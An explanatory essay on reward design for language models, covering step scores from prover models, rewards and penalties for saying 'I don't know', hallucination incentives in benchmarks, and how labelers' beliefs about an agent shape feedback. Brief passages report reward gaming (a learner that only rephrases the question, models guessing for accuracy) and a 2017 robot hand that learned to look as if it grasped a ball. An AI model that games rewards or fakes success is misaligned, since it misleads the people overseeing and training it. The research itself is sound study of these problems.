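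Outcome scores can filter out advice that a student cannot use. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) starts with the update implied by the student's own results and strengthens only the part that agrees with the teacher. With a teacher larger than the student, this beat standard on-policy distillation by 3.8 points on a maths competition and 29.2 points on logic puzzles. Weihs and colleagues' adaptive method similarly follows the expert only where the learner can.

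### Scoring steps by progress

Step scores face the same choice of standard. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure this chance with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the problem from before and after the step. The score is the step's advantage under the prover's policy μ, and training gives each step a credit of

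Qπ(s, a) + α × Aμ(s, a)

where π is the learner's policy and α sets the weight of the step score.

The strongest prover is a poor choice because it can solve the problem after almost any step. If the learner makes a mistake, the prover can start again, so its chance of success barely changes and good and bad steps both score about 0. Ideal marks are therefore usually uninformative here, rather than misleading as they were in the gamble. Rewarding the prover's chance of success, instead of the change in it, misleads the learner. When Setlur and colleagues tried this with strong provers, the learner only rephrased the question, because a strong prover is still likely to succeed after a rephrasing.

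The learner is also a poor prover for itself. Training on outcomes already estimates the learner's own advantages, so adding them again gives no new information. If the learner nearly always fails, its advantages are also all close to 0.

A convenient prover in between is the learner with several tries, K in all, keeping the best. If a single try succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the learner succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one:

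| Tries | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 |
| 8 | 83% | 34% | 50 |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 |
| 128 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The difference grows at first, then vanishes as the prover becomes able to succeed from anywhere. Setlur and colleagues prove that the learner's guaranteed improvement rises with the variance of the prover's scores across the learner's own steps, and falls if the prover's ranking of those steps is very different from the ranking implied by the learner's own results.

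The gamble shows why that second condition matters. With a flawless prover, the clumsy agent's credit is −2 for the risky action and −10α for the safe one, so any α above 0.2 teaches it to gamble. This happens because the credit for the opening move leaves out the prover's bad scores for later mistakes. Using the clumsy agent with four tries as the prover does not fix this, because all four tries fail only 13% of the time, which makes the gamble appear to be worth 7.4.

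On a pass-or-fail task, this kind of prover cannot reverse the learner's ranking, because 1 − (1 − q)^K always rises with q. Setlur and colleagues used maths problems with right or wrong answers, so they did not test the method on tasks with a safe option of middling value.

On those problems, using the step scores to guide a search through possible solutions was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. For a 2-billion-parameter learner, a prover with four tries worked better than provers with two or 32. When different models served as provers, a 9-billion model worked better for a 27-billion learner than the 27-billion model itself. In reinforcement learning, adding step scores raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome scores alone and needed about a sixth as much data. A 2-billion prover worked best for both 2-billion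 and 9-billion learners, even though both learners overtook it within a few updates.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) goes further and scores each step by how likely a policy that acts at random is to succeed after taking it. This can work in principle because a random policy has some chance of success from any point where success is possible, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring step never enters a dead end. But the method requires accurate estimates of these chances, which may be extremely small.

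Prover-based scores have not replaced outcome scores. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the usual practice as giving every token of an answer the same outcome score. Some newer methods combine the two. *VeriLogic* (2026), for example, scores each line of reasoning as well as the whole answer, and a verifier checks both.

On-policy distillation also provides detailed feedback, and research on it has reached a similar rule for choosing the model that gives the feedback. Setlur and colleagues want a prover whose scores distinguish between the learner's own steps, and *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* favours a teacher whose scores distinguish the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. A developer can test candidate teachers for this before training by having each one score a few hundred of the student's attempts whose results are already known.

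## Should a model be rewarded for saying it does not know?

Better teachers and step scores can help a model answer more questions correctly, but every real model still gets some questions it cannot answer. The safe response is then "I don't know". An ideal model never needs this response, so it loses nothing under a grading scheme that gives the response no credit. But the same scheme teaches a model that is often wrong to guess, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does.

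### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is above L / (1 + L). A designer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t can set L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

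For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model with a 90% chance of being right then averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 by answering, so it should answer. With a 60% chance it averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970. The designer can create the same incentive by rewarding "I don't know" instead of penalising errors, giving t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 0, 1 and −L, so the two schemes are equivalent.

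The rule does not depend on how good the model is. Suppose three models are each asked 100 questions. A flawless one is always right. A strong one has a 95% chance of being right on 90 of the questions and a 40% chance on the other 10. A weak one has a 90% chance on 30 of them and a 30% chance on the other 70. The table gives their average total scores.

| Model | No penalty, always answers | No penalty, abstains when unsure | Penalty of 3, always answers | Penalty of 3, abstains when unsure |
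|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Strong | 89.5 | 85.5 | 58 | 72 |
| Weak | 48 | 27 | −108 | 18 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the strong model gains 4 points by guessing and the weak one gains 21. With a penalty of 3, both do better to abstain when unsure, and the designer can use the same rule for both. The penalty has to reflect how much harm a wrong answer does, which depends on the task, not the model.

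The model must judge its own chance of being right. If it is right 60% of the time but estimates 90%, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A wrong estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true chance, so a model that mistakes a 95% chance for 85% still correctly chooses to answer.

Weak models can be as good as stronger ones at judging whether they will answer correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while a model that knows a little has to work out how far to trust its answer.

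### How grading can encourage guessing

OpenAI's article summarises *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which traces hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state as fact, to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer them from other text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

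This result assumes the model's probabilities are calibrated, which roughly means that they match how often things occur in the training text. The result does not make hallucination inevitable, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes anything up.

The second stage, which includes training on feedback, could teach a model to abstain when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining always earns 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of earning 1, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real chats on a ten-point scale, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

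OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking.

The argument is weakest in its step from tests to training. Developers do not have to train a model with a public benchmark's scoring rule, and OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers choose their data, methods and models by benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they give no example of a benchmark change leading to a model that guessed less.

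A different objection concerns the theory of the first stage. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, though it still assumes that someone can tell them apart. The paper also treats every error as equally bad and leaves out hedged answers such as "probably in autumn".

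Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state their penalties in the question, so that a model can adjust to them. They tested this idea in a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Four leading models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

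When the question did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

Models can respond to such instructions. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions when nobody mentioned scoring, but only 1.5% when told to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%. But stating the rule did not make the models good judges of their own knowledge. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better never to answer. Real users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so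 a model has to infer how much an error would matter.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Demonstrations can encourage guessing too. When a labeler writes the correct answer to a question, that answer is a perfect example for a model that knows the fact. But if the model does not know it, the example may teach it to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by varying the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate about other things rose linearly. The harm therefore came late in training, and Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination can even fall at first.

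*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings about the mechanism. Kang and colleagues found that when a model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses that accompanied unfamiliar questions in its training. Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. The paper adds that most of this work mixed several types of knowledge in one training set and tested only short questions without reference material, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the hallucinations.

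One remedy is to leave unfamiliar facts out of the training data. *Gradual Learning* (2024) reports research in which training on facts a model could probably already recall gave better test accuracy than training on everything. Kang and colleagues' finding suggests another. If a model copies whatever response it saw paired with unfamiliar questions in training, the labeler can make that response "I don't know".

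A method called R-Tuning trains a model to say when it does not know an answer. In one version, the developer samples 256 answers from the model to each training question and changes the label to "I don't know" if none of them is right. This is a clear example of fitted feedback, because the correct label depends on which model is being trained.

### What models gain and lose by abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its own method uses reinforcement learning with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up. The remaining responses were abstentions.

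| Feedback | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 53.1 |
| Correct answers to copy | 21.3 | 78.7 | 24.8 | 75.2 |
| The same, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 9.8 | 11.3 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Reward that separates abstaining from errors | 18.6 | 12.9 | 31.0 | 20.5 |

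Copying correct answers made both models worse on both counts. Changing the labels for unknown facts removed many errors but also a large share of the right answers. The reward that separated abstaining from errors kept more of the right answers and did not require finding out beforehand what each model knew.

With the three-way reward, the Qwen model gave 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than it did with the reward for right answers only, but also about 58 fewer wrong ones. The Llama model gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That is true of most uses, but perhaps not of brainstorming.

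The group-based training method described earlier helps explain the difference. If a model's attempts at a question are all wrong answers or abstentions, right-or-wrong grading gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. A separate score for abstaining puts the abstentions above the group's average. Right answers in the group raise that average, so abstentions can fall below it.

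*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### When a model stops answering

The scoring rule identifies the best policy, but training may not find it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a correct rule can train a model to refuse almost everything.

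For example, with a penalty of 3, the weak model described earlier loses an average of 1.08 points per question by always answering. If a single setting largely controls its willingness to answer every question, training lowers that setting. This removes the bad guesses, but it also stops the model from answering the 30 questions it would get right 90% of the time.

By then the model can hardly learn to answer again. If it answers with probability a, the push from the reward is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is one half and about 0.01 when a is 1%. Che and colleagues prove that the pull from the penalty for drifting from the starting model shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from −1.08 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

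Within ten training updates in the experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, in a single run. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions that an ordinary language model does not meet. A model with a separate setting for every question would not collapse.

Group-based training can cancel the effect of the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers. The answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the designer set the penalty for a threshold of 75%.

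The same division can cause too much abstention early on. *KARL* (2026) observes that when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always get a positive advantage. Once every attempt in the group abstains, the scores no longer differ and learning stops. *KARL* reports such a collapse with scores of +1, 0 and −1, the same scores Wei and colleagues used successfully. Before training, their Llama model also lost points by answering, but after training it still answered about half of the questions. So the method does not always lead to collapse, and neither paper shows when it will.

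Fitting the reward to the model is one way to reduce the risk. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates a model's chance of answering each training question correctly, scales that estimate, and sets the reward for refusing to 1 minus the result. Without the scaling, the reward for refusing would be 0.1 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time and 0.8 on one it gets right 20% of the time. The method also adjusts the reward if the model refuses too much or too little overall. But the estimates are made before this training, so they can become outdated as the model improves.

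Che and colleagues propose something different: make the model answer every question and report a confidence c, then hide the answer at the time of use if c is not above the threshold. Training rewards right answers and also scores the report by

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the average score changes at a rate of 2(q − c) as c increases, so the best report is c = q. The model never gets stuck in silence, because it never has the option of refusing during training. In Che and colleagues' experiments, this raised the share of questions answered, the accuracy and the quality of the confidence reports together.

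Right-or-wrong grading mixes up the standard for an answer with the limits of the model giving it. If the model also states its confidence, the labeler can hold the answer to the ideal standard, and the model's limits appear only in its confidence. The user can then pick a low confidence threshold for a pub quiz and a high one for the dose of a medicine.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training a 14-billion-parameter model to abstain with filtering its answers afterwards. They used thresholds of 65% and 85%. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains, though the runs were short, with 504 questions and 252 updates. A separately trained checker did better. On a set of trivia questions, it let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence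 let through answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Out of 100 questions, users would therefore see about 26 right answers with the checker and 16 with the filter, and between 4 and 5 wrong answers with either.

The checker did not generalize well to another set of factual questions, where it beat the confidence filter but scored worse than a system that never answered. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it on the trivia questions alone. One rule can serve every model only if the model or its checker can estimate how likely the model is to be right on the questions users ask.

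### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, shows how widely models differed in autumn 2026. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

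hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%.

By similar arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 means that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which of the two models is better depends on the cost of an error:

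| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

The last row may be unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more if its instructions had stated a penalty of 3.

A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with only a billion parameters. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that Cohere's Command A+ had a hallucination rate of 14% and an accuracy of 9%. If so, it got about 13% of the questions wrong, and its net score was slightly below that of a model that never answers.

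Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. The firm removed the easiest questions in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the improvement.

Leaderboards have also begun to move in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommended. Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its main index (*Intelligence Benchmarking*), so wrong guesses can count against a model in a prominent ranking. For a separate index, the firm adapted multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam by adding an option to decline.

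None of these results shows which training made one model guess more than another. The models differ in size, data and rewards, and a change of instructions alone lowered GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63% to 1.5%. To isolate the effect of feedback, a developer would have to train copies of one leading model with different penalties, as Wei and colleagues did with much smaller models.

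## What labelers assume about an AI, and how they could adjust

An automatic grader consistently applies whatever penalty for a wrong answer the developer sets, but human labelers are less predictable. When they compare two pieces of behaviour, they expect the AI to act a certain way next, and developers rarely ask them what they expect. In the belief-based model, that expectation can determine which of the gamble's opening moves a labeler prefers.

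### Watching a car crash first

Dandekar and colleagues tested for this effect by asking people to compare videos of driving. Beforehand, one group watched a car that drove competently, another watched a car that crashed, and a control group watched nothing. If beliefs about ability affect people's judgments, those who expect a skilled driver should tolerate more ambitious driving than those who expect a crash.

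The researchers started with 259 participants, kept 146 after filtering and analysed 46 in each group. The two groups that had watched a car differed significantly in their preferences (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance of scoring lower. Ignoring ties, those chances are 65.5% and 34.5%, which is a modest effect.

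Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study does not show what labelers assume when nobody tells them anything. It was too small to answer that question. If the control group were halfway between the other two, a test with 46 people per group would miss each difference about three times in four. Detecting each one 80% of the time would take about 220 people per group.

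The analysis also used only the answers that participants gave with high confidence. This is defensible because an unsure answer is close to a coin toss and would blur a real difference. But the videos may have changed how confident people were. Suppose that in both groups 60 of 100 answers favour the riskier driving and 40 the safer. After watching the competent car, people are sure of 45 of the risky answers and 20 of the safe ones. After watching the crash, they are sure of 30 of each. Among confident answers, the share favouring risk is then 69% in the first group and 50% in the second, even though the videos changed nobody's preference. That difference would still matter to a developer who trains only on confident labels, but it is a weaker finding than a change in preferences.

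The researchers also did not train an agent on these labels, as they acknowledge. Their grid-world experiment did test how labelers' beliefs affect a trained policy, but the labelers were simulated. It remains untested whether giving real people a more accurate picture of an agent leads to a better agent.

### Praising a bad dog

An older experiment gives clearer evidence that people adjust their feedback to the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each worker that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long route around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted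 path. After every step, the worker rated the dog's action on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

The dog behaved as usual for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all the workers marked the same first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average mark for the step | Ideal-based feedback predicts | Advantage over earlier behaviour predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | negative | positive |
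| Alright | −18.3 | negative | zero |
| Good | −10.8 | negative | negative |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. A fixed ideal standard cannot explain the reward for the bad dog. The advantage cannot explain why people punished the alright dog for doing what it always did. They seem to have given credit for progress while still expecting the dog to reach the ideal eventually. (The difference between the alright and good dogs was not statistically significant.)

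This habit matters more for absolute marks than for comparisons. When a labeler compares two actions in the same situation, the agent's usual performance affects both equally and cancels out, so only the forecast of what happens next matters. An absolute mark still depends on the agent's usual performance. For example, playing safe has an advantage of +2 if the clumsy agent always gambles, but 0 once it always plays safe. A reward model trained on both marks would learn a value in between, which is wrong for both agents.

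MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the habit is useful if training treats each mark as an advantage. Labelers can then praise an action less once the agent has learned it, and they can praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement but criticise it later. Their method, COACH, changes the policy directly in proportion to the mark. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes.

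An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as examples of a fixed value, and under it the robot kept forgetting what it had learned. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. Later, a single reward for staying lowered TAMER's estimate because it was less than the earlier burst, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer in these demonstrations knew both methods, so they provide little evidence of how ordinary labelers would fare.

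To give exact advantages, a trainer would have to see the learner's policy directly. MacGlashan and colleagues note that in practice, trainers estimate the policy from the learner's behavior.

### Can people learn a different standard?

If labelers' habits don't suit the training method, a developer can try to change them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used practice and feedback to teach people to compare routes in a delivery game by either partial return or regret. Each group had only ten people, but both moved significantly towards the standard they had learned.

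The researchers then trained people in the delivery game and had them label a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating. Training in regret also had less room to make a difference, because untrained people already tended to judge by regret.

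Rewording the question had smaller and less predictable effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with chance events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to both the rewards so far and the prospects from there. The only significant shift was an unintended one towards regret.

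Labels that fit the intended standard more closely didn't always produce better reward functions either. After people were trained in partial return, their labels matched it more closely, but the reward functions learned from those labels were worse than those learned from untrained people's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial-return comparisons.

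None of these standards accounts for a limited agent. Partial return doesn't forecast what the agent will do next, and regret assumes ideal play afterwards. Predicting what a limited agent will do next is probably even harder, because the labeler needs to know the agent's weaknesses as well as the rules of the game.

### Giving labelers a better picture of the agent

The simplest adjustment is to tell labelers what the agent gets wrong. For the gamble, they need only the agent's error rate on the follow-up, which someone has to measure. But a single figure can mislead. If the agent errs on 20% of easy gambles and 90% of hard ones, and half are hard, it errs on 55% overall. A labeler who knows only that figure will mark every gamble as a mistake, including the easy ones, which are worth 6 on average. Labelers may also apply a warning too broadly, such as by marking down an assistant's translations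 because they heard its arithmetic is poor.

Showing labelers samples of the agent's behaviour gives them more detail, but a few samples are unreliable. Suppose the agent errs 60% of the time, and each labeler watches some attempts at the follow-up and assumes that whatever happened more often is typical:

| Attempts watched | Chance of wrongly concluding that the agent usually succeeds |
|---|---|
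| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

If all the labelers watch the same five attempts, they will all make the same mistake about a third of the time. Showing each labeler a different random sample makes a shared mistake less likely. Samples also show only what the agent does now, whereas Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief by the policy that training will produce. Accurate footage of an early crash may still mislead labelers about what the car will be able to do after training.

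The developer can solve part of this problem by collecting labels in rounds. They train the agent on one batch, then show labelers its new behaviour and ask for more labels. Labelers then need to know only how the current agent behaves, and old labels have less time to go out of date. But if the first round teaches the clumsy agent to play safe, later samples will contain no gambles, and nobody will notice if the agent gets better at following up a gamble. To prevent this, the developer can make the agent gamble in some test attempts. The developer should also keep absolute marks from different rounds separate, because labelers may have judged the same action against different baselines.

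Developers could also ask labelers which action would be best for an agent that makes no mistakes and which would be best for this one. They could reuse the labels where the answers agree, since those don't depend on the agent's limits, and would know to revisit the rest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly suggest collecting separate datasets for different models of preference and combining what each reveals. But labelers would have to understand both the ideal agent and the actual one, and the wording experiments suggest that people may not answer the question the developer meant to ask. It may work better to ask how reliable an agent would have to be for the risk to be worth taking. The answer, 50% in the gamble, applies to agents of any skill.

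### Correcting labels afterwards

A developer can also let labelers work as usual and correct for their beliefs later. This is appealing when labelers misjudge what an AI has already done as well as what it will do next. In 2017, for example, a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical study of training on what looks good to people, describes how an AI can learn to make its performance seem better than it is, and gives a procedure for improving feedback by modelling what people believe.

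Suppose labelers in the gamble choose the risky action 88% of the time. If the developer knows the stakes and α is 1, the belief-based formula implies that the labelers expect an error rate of 40%. If they expected the true rate of 60%, the formula would predict that they choose the risky action only 12% of the time.

But developers usually collect labels because they do not know the stakes, and the same choices can then have several explanations. Labelers would also choose the risk 88% of the time if they imagined a flawless agent and thought a win was worth only 2:

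| Labelers' expected error rate | Value of a win | Value of a loss | How often they choose the risk | Value of the risk at a 60% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +10 | −10 | 88% | −2.0 |
| 0% | +2 | −1 | 88% | +0.2 |

Whether the clumsy agent should play safe or gamble depends on which reading of the labels is correct. More labels of the same kind will not resolve this, because labelers would make the same choices under either reading. The developer needs separate information about the labelers' beliefs, and could get it by asking them to predict how often the agent will succeed.

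The correction can also make labels too cautious by accounting for the agent's clumsiness twice. This happens if labelers have already allowed for it but the developer assumes they imagined a flawless agent. Labelers may be making other adjustments too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train an AI changed them, sometimes against their own judgement, to teach it norms they wanted it to have.

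### Calibrating labelers or manipulating them

If a short video can change people's labels, a developer can use one to get the labels it wants. Dandekar and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration, which brings labelers' beliefs closer to what the agent can do and leaves the judgement to them, from manipulation, which pushes their beliefs towards whatever will produce a particular answer.

This limit is sensible, but it conflicts with the paper's own definition of an ideal belief, which a false belief can satisfy. One grid-world agent did best when labelers were wrong about its noise, so a developer would have had to deceive them to give them the ideal belief. There is a practical reason to be honest as well as a moral one. Outside a simulation, a developer can measure an agent's error rate but will seldom know which false belief about it would work better than the truth.

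A developer can also manipulate labelers with accurate material. For example, showing them only clips of crashes gives them a false impression of the agent's performance, even if every clip is genuine. The developer can guard against this by choosing clips at random and stating the agent's overall success rate.

### Whose judgement is it?

How far a developer may adjust labels depends on why it wanted other people's labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about something the designers do not know, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne does not discuss labelers' beliefs about an agent's abilities, but the distinction has clear consequences for them.

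Labelers whose job is to apply the designers' judgement should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and favoured labelers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The designers can tell these labelers what to assume about the agent, train them with worked examples and overrule them, so the designers are responsible for any mistake about the agent's abilities.

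If labelers supply evidence, the designers should give them accurate information but avoid coaching them towards particular answers, because evidence that repeats the designers' opinion adds little. Coyne recommends choosing people for what they know about the question, which is a reason to divide the question up. A doctor may know better than an AI developer how much harm a wrong dose would do, but tests can measure how often a model gets doses wrong. Asking the doctor only for a preference between two answers mixes the doctor's expertise with a guess about the model's error rate.

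Developers have the least freedom to adjust labels when the labelers have the authority to decide. Suppose an agent gambles with public money, and a representative panel decides how much risk it may take. The developer can tell the panel the agent's error rate, and arguably should, since the panel would otherwise decide without knowing it. But if the developer rewrites the panel's labels afterwards to show what better-informed people would have chosen, the decision is no longer the panel's. It would be better to give the panel the missing information and let it vote again.

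Coyne regards authority and extension as incompatible, because selecting people for agreement, calibrating them with worked examples and overruling them would all destroy the independence that gives a panel its standing. Coyne uses "calibrating" to mean correcting people's judgements of what is good, while Dandekar and colleagues use it to mean correcting people's beliefs about the agent. A panel can stay independent if it accepts a measured error rate, but not if it lets the developer decide which losses are acceptable.

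When instructions are unclear, labelers have to choose a role for themselves. Coyne notes that labelers told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, their own views or those of the community. They also aren't told whether to imagine a flawless model or the real one. Two labelers may then disagree about the gamble because one cares more about losses than the other, or because one expects fewer losses, and averaging their labels hides the difference. Coyne's main recommendation is to split labelling into separate dimensions, each with its own procedure. The agent's ability could be one of those dimensions.

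### One label from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to train the clumsy agent and asks labelers to compare the gamble's two opening moves. Only the company's money is at stake, so the labelers can reasonably apply the company's judgement. The company tells them that a loss is as bad as a win is good, so taking the risk breaks even at an error rate of 50%.

The company then has the agent take the risky action 400 times, regardless of what the agent would have chosen. It gets the follow-up wrong 240 times. The estimated error rate is therefore 60%, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate is very probably above 50%. Labelers receive this estimate and a random sample of the attempts.

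They answer that a flawless agent should take the risk but this agent should play it safe. Because the answers differ, the company records the agent's version and the break-even rate with the label. It doesn't need to do this for the follow-up, where the same choice is better for every agent and labelers can judge it by the ideal standard.

The training method determines which answer the company should use. If training adds up accurate ideal marks over the agent's own complete attempts, the totals already rank playing safe higher, so the company can use the ideal answer. If training learns directly from comparisons of the opening move, as in Dandekar and colleagues' grid world, the company should use the answer for this agent.

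That answer assumes that the error rate will stay at 60%. Suppose practice might bring it down to 20%, where the gamble is worth 6. If the company could never change the label and cared only about the final policy, it should favour the risk whenever the chance c of such an improvement satisfies

6c − 2(1 − c) > 0

which means whenever c is above one in four. A company that can change the label has a better option. It can keep the label that favours playing safe and train the follow-up separately, by starting practice attempts just after the risky action.

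After this practice, the company runs another 400 forced gambles and counts 180 errors. The error rate is now about 45%, so the risk is worth +1 on average and the label should change to favour it. The error rate is only two standard errors below the break-even rate, so a cautious company might run more tests first. It does not need to ask the labelers again, because it has already recorded their break-even rate.
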